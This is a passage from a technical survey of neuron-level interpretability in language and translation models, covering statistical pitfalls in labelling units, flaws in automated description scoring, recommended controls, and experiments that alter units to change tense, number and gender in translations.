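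The repetition is meant to make fragments of different lengths comparable. Na and colleagues tried several other scores and found that they favoured long phrases. One of these scores compares how common a fragment is in the unit's top sentences with how common it is overall. If "law" occurs in eight of the top ten sentences and in 2% of a corpus of a million sentences, it is 40 times more common in the top ten. A long phrase that occurs in one of the ten and nowhere else is 100,000 times more common there, so it scores far higher than "law" even though it appears in only one sentence.

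To check the labels, Na and colleagues measured the selectivity of each unit:

$$\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max - \min}$$

Here μ₊ is the unit's average activation on text containing the labels, μ₋ is its average on training sentences without them, and the denominator is the range of its activations over all training sentences. Selectivity was highest when the text consisted of repeated labels, but this result is partly circular because the method picks labels that strongly activate the unit when repeated. Selectivity on ordinary sentences containing the labels, which are a fairer test, was lower but still higher than on random sentences.

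They also report that more than 90% of units are interpretable, but the criterion looks easy to meet. It compares a unit's activation on repeated text with its activation on its top sentences. If a unit is active on only one word, the other words in an ordinary sentence dilute its activation, whereas text that just repeats that word has no other words to dilute it. Even a weak response to a single word could therefore pass.

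Repeating a fragment also removes its normal context. The list-number unit would be active at most on the first "31" in "31 31 31 31", and averaging over the sentence would hide even that. The choice of candidates also limits the method. One unit in an English-French model had top sentences full of commas, but it got no useful label because the candidates were all words, phrases or parts of words.

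In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations* (2021), Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda collected far more sentences and left them unaltered. They ran 82 million sentences through BERT and, for each unit, kept the 10,000 with the highest average activation. They labelled these with parts of speech, using a tagger, and with information from the sources, such as topic or whether a message was positive. They then used a pattern-mining program to find frequent words and sequences, including sequences with gaps. They did not try a translation model, but nothing in the method is specific to BERT.

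For one unit in the third layer, 91.7% of the tags in the top sentences were nouns, compared with 27.7% in the whole collection. Oba and colleagues call it a noun unit and add that it responds to people's names, because its most frequent words include "william", "john" and "edward" and its mined patterns include "Sir William".

A third possible description of this unit is that it responds to short sentences, since its top sentences average 3.8 tokens, against 18.9 in the whole collection. Oba and colleagues call another unit a short-sentence unit. Its top sentences average 3.5 tokens, and 67.5% of their tags are nouns. The two profiles are similar enough that either label could apply to either unit. Averaging may have contributed, as it can with word pieces, because one very active name raises the average of a three-word sentence far more than that of a thirty-word one.

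Collecting the sentences took about ten hours on a server with eight graphics processors. Mining took about five minutes per unit, or 32 days for all 9,216 units if run one after another. Much less text may be enough. In a separate run on Wikipedia, 96% of the sentences in the units' top-1,000 lists were already final after about two million sentences.

The 10,000 sentences are still only about 0.01% of the collection. They show what is common where the unit is most active, which is closer to precision than to recall. Finding out how the unit responds to the millions of other sentences that contain a personal name requires labelling names in new text and scoring the unit as before.

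## How chance and selection make a pattern look meaningful

Labelling text takes much longer than looking at a heat map, so it helps to know how often a heat map would look meaningful if its unit held no information. This happens surprisingly often when the heat map contains only a few relevant words.

### Six verbs and 500 units

Bau and colleagues name six verbs in the plot of their tense unit. The unit tends to be positive on the three present-tense verbs and negative on the three past-tense ones. Suppose instead that a unit's activations were pure noise, equally likely to be positive or negative on each verb regardless of the others. The six signs could then come out in 64 ways. Two of these separate the tenses perfectly, since a unit's sign is arbitrary and a reader would accept either direction. The chance is 2/64, or 1/32, so in a layer of 500 noise units the expected number of apparent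 tense units is

$$500 \times \frac{1}{32} \approx 16$$

This holds even if the units aren't independent. If many of them are near-copies, the false tense units tend to appear in groups, but their average number is still 16.

A reader who forgives exceptions will find many more of them, while adding verbs quickly brings the number down.

| What the reader accepts as a tense unit | Chance for one noise unit | Expected number among 500 |
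|---|---|---|
| All six signs fit | 1/32 | 16 |
| At least five of the six signs fit | 7/32 | 109 |
| Some cut-off, not necessarily zero, separates the six verbs | 1/10 | 50 |
| All ten signs fit, on five verbs of each tense | 1/512 | 1 |
| All twenty signs fit, on ten verbs of each tense | 1/524,288 | 0.001 |

The third row matters because people tend to compare colours with each other, whatever value the scale shows as white.

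These figures hold only if the reader was looking for tense from the start. More often, the reader sees the plot first and then thinks of a property. About 31% of noise units, or 156 of the 500, would be positive on three of the six verbs and negative on the other three. A reader who sees such a plot can try tense, number, spelling, word length and place in the sentence until one fits.

A strong correlation is less likely to arise by chance over many tokens, but the researcher still has to allow for having picked the best of many units. Over *n* independent tokens, the correlation between a noise unit and a label has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. Ignoring sign, the strongest correlation among 500 noise units is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. Among 12,288, the number of feed-forward units in a base transformer's encoder, it is about 4.1.

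| Independent tokens | Correlation of the best of 500 noise units | Correlation of the best of 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Tokens in running text are not independent, though, and a recurrent network makes this worse because each state carries over much of the previous one. If a unit and a label both have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

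$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.105\,n$$

So 10,000 tokens count as only about 1,050 independent ones, and the best of 500 noise units would reach 0.10 rather than 0.03. This matters only when both the unit and the label change slowly, so it affects properties that last for several words, such as being inside brackets, much more than properties that change from word to word. Tense is in between, since neighbouring verbs often share it.

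The plot of six verbs is therefore weak evidence for a tense unit by itself, but Bau and colleagues have better evidence. Their development text contains about 4,460 tensed verbs. With that many, the best of 500 noise units would correlate with tense at only about 0.05, too weakly to be a useful detector, whereas the tense unit reached an F1 of 0.56 even in the preprint. The unit also has counterparts in other models. Its best matches in the other English-Arabic models and the English-French ones have correlations between 0.48 and 0.69, ignoring sign. Separately trained networks would not share their noise, so these matches are not due to chance. The units must be responding to something in the text, and the labelled verbs connect it with tense, though it could still be the form of the word rather than its tense.

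### Top examples from one kind of text

Many interpretations of a unit start from the examples that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that these examples can suggest a different concept in every corpus, which adding more text of the same kind would not reveal.

Their main example is unit 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, they described a character taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who had used only one of these corpora would have reached a clear and confident interpretation of the unit.

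To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four corpora, one of Quora questions, two of Wikipedia text, and one of online novels. The researchers represented each sentence by a vector of 768 elements, taken from the marker that opens the input, and treated each element as a unit. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten sentences that activated a unit most strongly, some held the ten that scored highest on a random direction (a weighted sum of all the elements with random weights), and some held ten sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not which kind of set it was.

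| How the ten sentences were selected | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest value in a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences are real, in the sense that randomly drawn sentences rarely have them. But random directions have them as often as units do, so finding a pattern is no evidence that the unit has a special role. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. The samples are small, with five to eight units per corpus, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large for that to matter much.

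The explanation lies mostly in how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content get similar vectors, so each corpus forms a cloud of points with many small clusters. In any direction, some cluster lies furthest out, and its sentences share a topic. Another corpus occupies a different region and has a different cluster at its edge. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked both parts of this account. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. When annotators saw a pattern, the top sentences were more like close neighbours of one another, although the overlap was small (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.010 for sets without a pattern).

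The most unusual 1% of Quora sentences, those furthest from the rest, also accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. One of them, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units. Removing these sentences didn't eliminate the illusion.

Some patterns hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a unit's activation, cut it into five equal parts, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one part to the next. Five frequencies in random order would do this 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs did, and only 1.9% did in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a pair is extremely unlikely to show a trend by chance in four corpora independently, but most of the trends found in a single corpus did not generalise.

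It is uncertain how far this applies to translation models. BERT's elements belong to a transformer's running vector, and single LSTM cells may well respond more consistently across different texts. But Bau and colleagues trained and tested their models on United Nations documents, which are narrower than any of the four corpora. A unit that responds to "2015" in UN text might respond to prices or house numbers in a novel.

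### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated properties, produces the same mistake with single words. Suppose a unit's activation averages 1.0 on months and 0.8 on currencies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, and a corpus has 1,000 tokens of each kind. The tenth-highest activation on a month will be about 1.23. A currency token would need an activation 4.3 standard deviations above the currency average to reach the top ten, and the chance that any of the 1,000 does is about 1%. The top-ten list will almost certainly contain only months, although half of the unit's strong activations are on currencies. In a set of exchange-rate reports that mention few dates, the same unit would look like a currency unit.

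A common explanation for polysemantic units is that a model has to represent more properties than it has units, so some units represent several. *DUNE* (2026) gives three examples from one layer of a small Gemma language model. Unit 139 responds to the code that styles web pages and to conversational prose, unit 331 to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and unit 543 to mathematical notation and everyday prose. On an automatic test of how well a single description fits each unit, they scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 respectively. Unit 543 scored highest even though the two things it responds to have little in common, so a high score doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning.

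The catalogue of units and directions that Bau and colleagues compiled for an English-Spanish model may contain such a case. One direction, which they describe as "noisy", is positive on dates and on text inside quotation marks or brackets, and negative on "in", "at" and full stops. Years in UN documents are often inside brackets, so the top examples could easily be tokens with both properties. To separate the two, a researcher would need to test the direction on years outside brackets and on bracketed phrases without years.

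### Labels that change with the reader

Readers may label a unit differently even when they have the same words as evidence. The catalogue covers four rankings, so a unit can appear more than once. The comment on unit 228 is "Unknown" in the MaxCorr list and "Possibly determiners" in the regression list, although both lists give the same words: "'s", "the", "this", "on" and "that". "The", "this" and "that" can all be determiners, and a possessive "'s" has a similar function, but "on" is a preposition. Word identity explains 96% of the unit's variance, so its behaviour is very regular even though its label is uncertain.

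Bau and colleagues give different labels to two other units that depend on position almost equally. Position in the sentence explains 50% of the variance of unit 348, which they label "Position", and 48% of the variance of unit 46, which they label "Unknown".

Of the 80 entries in the catalogue, nine are "Unknown" and another nine begin with "Possibly". Most published lists of units are less open about uncertainty. Some of the firmer labels also look doubtful. "United" is among the examples for a preposition unit, presumably because of its context, such as following "the" in "the United Nations". An opening bracket is listed with "one", "a" and "an" for a unit labelled "Indefinite determiners", which doesn't cover it. The bracket also appears, more understandably, for a unit that Bau and colleagues describe as responding to tokens meaning "in other words", such as "namely" and "i.e.".

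A neuron's label is only as useful as the predictions we can draw from it. The next page of text could disprove "active on 'a', 'an' and 'one'", but "possibly determiners" is so vague that almost any result would be compatible with it.

### Tests of written descriptions

This looseness became a bigger problem when language models began to write the labels. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 units in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by simulation. GPT-4 used the description to predict the unit's activation at every token of some text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

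Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). For each unit, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted the description, and checked whether the unit was active. They also searched a large corpus for words on which the unit was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the description. They confirmed by hand that over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

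In this test, the description predicts the unit's activity. Precision is the share of words fitting the description that activate the unit. It averaged 0.64, so about a third of the words that should have activated a unit didn't. Recall is the share of activating words that fit the description. It averaged 0.50, so half of the words that activated a unit were outside its description. The F1 was 0.56. One unit described as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day.

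The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as active, since the OpenAI team claimed only to account for a unit's strongest activations. The descriptions still do better than chance, because pairing them with random units gave an F1 of 0.00. More worryingly, the simulation score barely predicted which of these descriptions were good. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although all 300 descriptions had similarly high scores, which limits how strong any correlation could be.

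Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Simulation used ten pieces of text per unit, five with the unit's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five pieces all contain "2000", so they fit the description. The error can show only if one of the five random pieces contains "2001". If one piece in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

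The wording of the descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". Another common form, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the unit. Huang and colleagues suggest that the descriptions might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language. This would be easy for many units in translation models, since "a number at the start of a sentence" can be written as one line of code.

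Later work confirms that the choice of examples and scoring method matters a great deal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that showing people only a unit's top examples measures recall alone. If a unit is active on dogs and cats, every top picture shows an animal, so "animal" does as well as the correct answer, "pet". The paper compares 18 scoring methods by randomly removing half of a correct concept's labels, or adding extra ones, and checking whether the score drops. Only five passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. The area under the ROC curve failed, as did correlation on a mixture of top and random examples, the method the OpenAI team used. In line with this, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random text than on such a mixture.

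Much recent work describes features instead of units. A feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero at any given token. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. Judging descriptions of features raises the same problems as judging descriptions of units, so the results are relevant to units too.

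*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined existing descriptions of 1,000 units in a Llama language model, sampling both high and lower activations. One of its measures was purity, which is whether strong activations occur only on text that fits the description. Many units with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores had worse purity than the rest and were hardly better on other measures of fit. The paper also notes that many tests, like lists of top words, ignore negative activations.

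The most common error in describing a feature is making the description too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares descriptions of features with exact text patterns. About half of the descriptions were essentially perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. The paper gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", the description "the word Tom" is too broad but still gets a perfect score.

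These error rates depend on the reference labels, which can be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a manual review of 100 descriptions that an automatic judge had scored zero. The model that wrote the descriptions was at fault in only 27% of cases. The reference label was poor in 43.5%, the judge was wrong in 11%, and most of the rest involved features that were active too rarely to predict.

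A simple rule can do well on some of these tests without using the description at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for unit and feature descriptions. In these tests, a language model sees a description and a short text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Most of the positive examples were cut so that the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got 97.9% right (averaging over positive and negative examples), compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and under another assumption about them the rule got 88.0%, so its lead is less certain than the first figure suggests. Chen also found little sign that the language models used this shortcut. Even so, a high score on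 such a test is poor evidence that a description is right, because a rule that ignores the description can also score well.

A different flaw in OpenAI's data is that the five top examples always come first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five examples and none in the rest therefore has an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4 reached 0.160 on the same 400 units when given the description.

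### Controls

Each of the controls below removes one ordinary explanation for a convincing plot, and leaves others open.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge randomly chosen units in the same way | Any unit would show such a pattern | The unit may differ from the others for an unrelated reason |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained model | The network's design and input alone produce the pattern | The model may have learned something that merely resembles the label |
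| Shuffle the labels | The best of many units matched by luck | The unit may follow a different property that goes with the label |
| Use a second corpus | The pattern belongs to one kind of text | Both corpora may share a bias |
| Sample from the whole activation range | The label fits only the strongest activations | The sample may miss rare words |
| Hide from raters which examples are the unit's | Raters saw what they expected | Raters may agree on a label that is too broad |

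Shuffling is the simplest way to account for the 500 comparisons. The researcher assigns the tense labels to the verbs at random, finds the best of the 500 units for these meaningless labels, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real best score is higher than 950 of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. This method needs no formula and works even if the units are correlated. For properties that last several words, the researcher should instead swap the labels of whole sentences of similar length, because shuffling word by word would destroy the slow changes that make false matches likely. A cruder alternative is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of units. With 500 units and 100 independent tokens, a correlation then has to exceed about 0.38 to be significant.

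Chen's version instead shuffles the descriptions, so that each feature is paired with a different feature's description. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scoring model's average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the real descriptions and 0.013 when it was given the shuffled ones, which shows that it was using the content of the descriptions. The comparison can also reveal descriptions that are accurate but not specific. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies it to features of models that control robots. The real descriptions did better in 11 of 12 cases. One real description scored 0.97, but descriptions of other features scored 0.92 when substituted for it, because several features on that task involved moving objects.

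Comparison with an untrained model helps to rule out both lucky correlations and effects that are much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper repeats the exercise with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT model with random weights. Several directions correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but not the second kind of false result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found this second kind on a large scale. In many settings, descriptions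 of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

Translation units have the same problem. Bau and colleagues' models build word vectors from characters, so words ending in "-s" would probably get somewhat similar vectors even with random weights, and some of the 500 units would separate these words from the rest. An untrained encoder could therefore contain a passable plural-noun detector. The preprint's F1 of 0.87 for the best plural unit would be more informative if compared with the best score from such an encoder, which takes minutes to set up because it needs no training.

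*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good recent example of how to sample. The language model that writes a feature's description is given the feature's ten strongest examples and five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. A different language model then tests the description on separate articles, using up to 50 active examples from across the activation range and 50 inactive ones. A harder test uses text on which a similar feature is active but this one is not. The paper includes 100 randomly chosen features as well as the 100 that do the most damage when removed. For LSTM units, the quarters should also cover negative activations.

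Raters also need controls, because some report patterns more readily than others. In the experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, one annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. Hiding the source of each set stops raters from favouring the unit, but it doesn't remove this difference. It helps to give raters a choice instead of asking whether they see a pattern. If they read a label and have to pick the unit's examples out of five sets, four of them from other units, they will be right 20% of the time by guessing, however readily they see patterns.

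## Changing a unit to test what it does

A unit can detect tense perfectly without affecting any translation. The decoder receives each encoder unit's value through weights, and if the weights on a tense unit are near zero, it will produce the same Spanish whatever the unit's value. Training could easily lead to such weights, for instance on a unit that only helps the encoder process later words. The heat map and the F1 score could look the same whether or not the decoder uses the unit. To find out, a researcher has to change the unit's value and see whether the translation changes.

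### The protocol

Bau and colleagues did this for tense, number and gender in an English-Spanish model. Their procedure has five steps, shown here for changing past tense to present.

1. They tagged the English sentences and the human Spanish translations with spaCy. "Supported" and "apoyó" both count as past.
2. They linked each English word to its Spanish counterpart with fast_align, an alignment program that they had trained on 2 million sentences of UN text.
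3. For every encoder unit, they fitted a Gaussian model that predicts the tag of the Spanish word from the unit's activation on the English word. This gave them a ranking of the units.
4. They ran the encoder, replaced the values of the top *k* units at the chosen English word with a number α, and then ran the decoder.
5. They tagged the new translation and aligned it with the English. The change succeeded if "supported" now aligned with a present-tense word.

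The third step takes its labels from the Spanish word, because the aim is to find units that can change the Spanish, whereas the earlier tests on labelled text predicted properties of the English word. By the fourth step, the encoder has already finished, so the vectors of the other words still hold any traces of the original tense. The decoder can use these traces too, which makes the test harder to pass.

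The paper defines α using two averages:

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

In the text, μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the property to change from, μ₂ is its average for the property to change to, and β sets the size of the change. With these definitions, the formula moves the unit the wrong way. Suppose a unit averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.4 on present-tense ones. To change past to present, μ₁ is −0.4 and μ₂ is 0.4, so β = 1 gives −1.2, which is even further from the present-tense average. Either β has to be negative, or the definitions of μ₁ and μ₂ are swapped. A swap seems more likely, because β = 0 would then give the present-tense average and larger values would overshoot it. The published version has the same formula. The error probably didn't affect the results, since Bau and colleagues tried a range of values and reported success as a function of α.

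### Results for tense, number and gender

Tense was the easiest property to change, and it took only one unit. The table shows the tense of the Spanish word after the change, at the best value of α.

| Original tense | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
| Present | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

The verb kept its original tense in only 7% of cases when changing past to present and 8% when changing present to past. Most of the gap between the 67% and 49% success rates comes from the "neither" cases, in which the English verb no longer aligned with any tensed word. These made up 25% of past verbs and 42% of present ones. Among words that ended up with a single tense, the change worked 91% of the time from past to present and 86% from present to past.

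Bau and colleagues count a translation that loses the tense as a partial success. That is reasonable if the model replaced "supported" with a phrase like "en apoyo de" (in support of), but a garbled translation that caused a tagging or alignment error would also be counted in this column. Some verbs would be in the column even if the unit were left unchanged, because translators often turn verbs into nouns. The table has no row for unmodified translations, so we can't tell how many of the 1,674 cases the change caused. Bau and colleagues also don't compare the results with those from changing randomly chosen units by the same amount, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the tense unit.

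At the best success rate, the change lowered BLEU by about 2 points, a small loss compared with that from erasing the top 50 units. But BLEU is an awkward measure here because the reference translations probably kept their original tense, so every successful change would also have lowered the score. The 2-point loss could therefore come mostly from verbs that changed as intended or mostly from damage elsewhere in the sentence.

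Number and gender were harder to change than tense. The best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, each using the top five units, and changing more units didn't help. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model spreads these properties over more units than it does tense. A simpler explanation for gender may be that many Spanish nouns have no suitable synonym of the other gender. Verbs have both past and present forms, but most nouns have one fixed gender. "Comité" is always masculine, so the only way to make the translation of "committee" feminine is to use a different noun, such as "comisión".

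This also limits what the result means for gender bias, which partly motivated the work. Google Translate had translated a Turkish sentence with a genderless pronoun as "he is a doctor" and a similar one as "she is a nurse". In the NeuroX paper, Dalvi and colleagues propose correcting such output by finding the units responsible for gender and changing their values. The experiment, however, changed the grammatical gender of Spanish nouns in UN documents. Choosing between "he" and "she" might be easier because it doesn't require a synonym, but nobody tested it in these models.

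### The scale of the settings

The paper also gives example translations, which Bau and colleagues describe as cherry-picked. These are the settings that changed "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" from past to present (for Chinese, from no marked tense to an action in progress):

| Target language | Value of α |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 10 |
| French | −20 |
| Spanish | 0 |
| Russian | −1 |
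| Chinese | −50 |

An LSTM's hidden state is always between −1 and 1, so the encoder could never produce values of 10, −20 or −50. The signs of these numbers suggest that they are not values of β, the multiplier in the formula. The formula already accounts for the direction of each unit, so the same change of tense should need a β of the same sign in every language. Instead, the setting is positive for Arabic and negative for French, Russian and Chinese. This follows the direction of the units, because the units in those three models that best match the Arabic tense unit all correlate negatively with it.

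The values are probably raw activations, since the paper mentions no rescaling and a poster by Dalvi and colleagues states that α replaces the unit's activation. The distance from an average verb to the French setting would then be about 25 times the 0.8 gap between past and present in the earlier example. Measuring the values in standard deviations wouldn't solve the problem, because if a unit had a standard deviation of 0.3, a setting of −20 standard deviations would still mean an activation of about −6.

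A further problem with the Spanish example is that its values don't fit the transition from past to imperfect to present that Bau and colleagues describe. The model wrote the present "apoya" with the unit set to 0 and the imperfect "apoyaba" (was supporting) at −3. For the imperfect to lie between the past and the present, the unit's original value would have to be below −3, which is impossible for a hidden state. If the original value was between −1 and 0, the order from lowest to highest is imperfect, past, present. The imperfect is therefore more likely to be a side effect of an extreme setting than a step between past and present.

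### What an out-of-range setting shows

Almost any unit can look important if it is set to a large enough value. Suppose the log odds of the decoder choosing the present tense over the past are −4 + 0.2*x*, where *x* is the unit's value. Over the natural range from −1 to 1, the unit changes the probability of the present from 1.5% to 2.2%, so it has almost no effect on tense. At *x* = 30, the log odds are 2 and the probability is 88%. A researcher who tried only this value would conclude that the unit controls tense.

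The result at 30 shows that the unit can affect the verb and in which direction, but not that this effect matters in ordinary translation. An extreme setting is more useful when nothing happens, because the decoder probably doesn't use a unit that has no effect even at 30 and −30.

Extreme settings can also affect other words in the translation. While the decoder writes the Arabic for "efforts", it might put 5% of its attention on "supported". If the tense unit is set to 10 at that verb, the verb adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the weighted average the decoder receives. An ordinary present-tense verb with an activation of 0.4 would add less even with all of the attention. This could explain why the Arabic translation gained an extra verb and became "the efforts that the authorities invest", although the researchers had altered only "supported". The decoder may also attend to the wrong words, because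 the attention scores depend on the same vectors.

The examples with small settings are better evidence. Raising a number unit from 0 to 0.125 changed the translation of "The interested parties" from "Las partes interesadas" to "La parte interesada". The article and the adjective became singular along with the noun, though the researchers altered the unit only at "parties". Bau and colleagues attribute the agreement to the decoder's knowledge of Spanish. But setting the same unit to 0.5 or 1 produced the nonsensical "Gran útil" (roughly "great useful"). Those values are possible for an LSTM's hidden state but may be far outside this unit's usual range.

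"Gran útil" is singular, so the protocol could count it as a success, because it checks the grammatical label but not the meaning. The gender example has a milder version of this problem. Settings of −0.25 and −0.5 replaced "partes" with the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties or matches, and turned the adjective into "interados", which isn't a Spanish word.

In the Spanish tense example, the unit was set to 0, which is within its range, but the result has another possible explanation. Setting the unit to 0 may only remove the evidence for the past tense, leaving the decoder to choose the more common tense, which in this text is the present (3,235 verbs against 1,225). This could also partly explain why changing past to present worked better than the reverse. Setting the unit to its average over all verbs would test this. If the decoder needs a positive signal for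 the present, it should switch less often at that average than at a typical present-tense value.

### Encoded and used information

Bau and colleagues chose which units to change by how well each unit predicted the property. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue that selecting units this way can go wrong in two ways. They tested the approach on M-BERT, a multilingual language model with 768 units per layer, using 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 properties and three layers.

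They compared three rankings of units. The first uses the weights of a linear classifier, as in the linguistic correlation analysis of Dalvi and colleagues. The second adds one unit at a time to a Gaussian classifier, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did. The third, which is their own, needs no classifier and sorts units by how much each unit's average activation differs between values of the property.

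Researchers had usually judged a ranking by giving its top units to the classifier that produced it and measuring accuracy. A high score could come from a good ranking or from a good classifier. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested both classifiers with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. In about half the combinations, the top units beat random ones and random ones beat the bottom units, as expected. In many of the others, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or lowest-ranked units than the linear classifier did with its own best units. In some combinations, the Gaussian classifier failed and the linear one did better with a random or reversed ranking.

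Part of the Gaussian classifier's advantage came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with a control task in which every word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A classifier can only learn these labels by memorising them. One that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control therefore gives much weaker evidence about grammar than one that scores 90% and 70%. The Gaussian classifier had the smaller gap between the two scores once it used enough units. Memorising was particularly helpful for parts of speech, because a small set of pronouns, determiners and similar words makes up much of the text.

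For small sets of units, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The Gaussian method therefore seems good at finding a few informative units, even though its accuracy makes its ranking look better than it is. Memorisation matters less for the translation protocol, which fits its Gaussian model to single units.

The second pitfall, that a unit can encode a property the model doesn't use, is more serious for translation work. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing units and checking which word M-BERT then predicted. They counted a change as correct only if the word kept its dictionary form and changed the chosen property. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" is correct, but changing it to "prepared" is not. This check would have excluded "Gran útil".

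Setting M-BERT's units to zero was uninformative. In most combinations, the researchers could erase about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or, after 600 or more erasures, punctuation. M-BERT is much more robust to erasure than the LSTM translators, perhaps because the researchers hid no words, so the model only had to reproduce a word in its input.

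Shifting the units towards the other value worked much better. The new activation of each selected unit is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(q_{\text{to}} - q_{\text{from}})$$

where *q* is the unit's average activation for each value of the property, and α here is a multiplier that falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the last. Unlike the formula in the translation paper, this one moves the unit in the right direction. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units gave the correct change for 37% of words, with a total error rate of 49%. Erasing the same 50 units gave 0% and 1%.

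The next table shows the share of correct changes in layer 12 at the point where shifting more units stopped helping, with the number of units in parentheses.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

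The Gaussian ranking did well with classifiers but worst here, which supports the claim that encoding a property is different from using it. Antverg and Belinkov also conclude that ranking units by the difference in averages tends to find those the model uses. That conclusion is less certain, because the size of each shift is proportional to the same difference. The ranking therefore selects the units that the formula moves furthest, and it would have an advantage even if the model used every unit equally. Shifting every unit by the same number of standard deviations would be a fairer comparison. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as the ranking by difference in averages.

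The shifts are also large. A multiplier of 1 moves a unit from its average for one value to its average for the other, and a multiplier of 8 moves it well past that second average. Antverg and Belinkov tried multipliers from 1 to 12 and found that low ones produced few correct changes. So these results, like those with a French setting of −20, may partly describe how the model behaves when its units are pushed far outside their normal range.

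### Combinations that never occur naturally

Keeping a single unit within its normal range doesn't fully solve the problem, because its value may still be abnormal in combination with those of the other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for patching, which replaces a unit's value with its value from another input. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input to the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. With enough patches, some activations will fall outside the natural distribution unless it is a box with sides parallel to the units' axes, which would require the units to vary independently.

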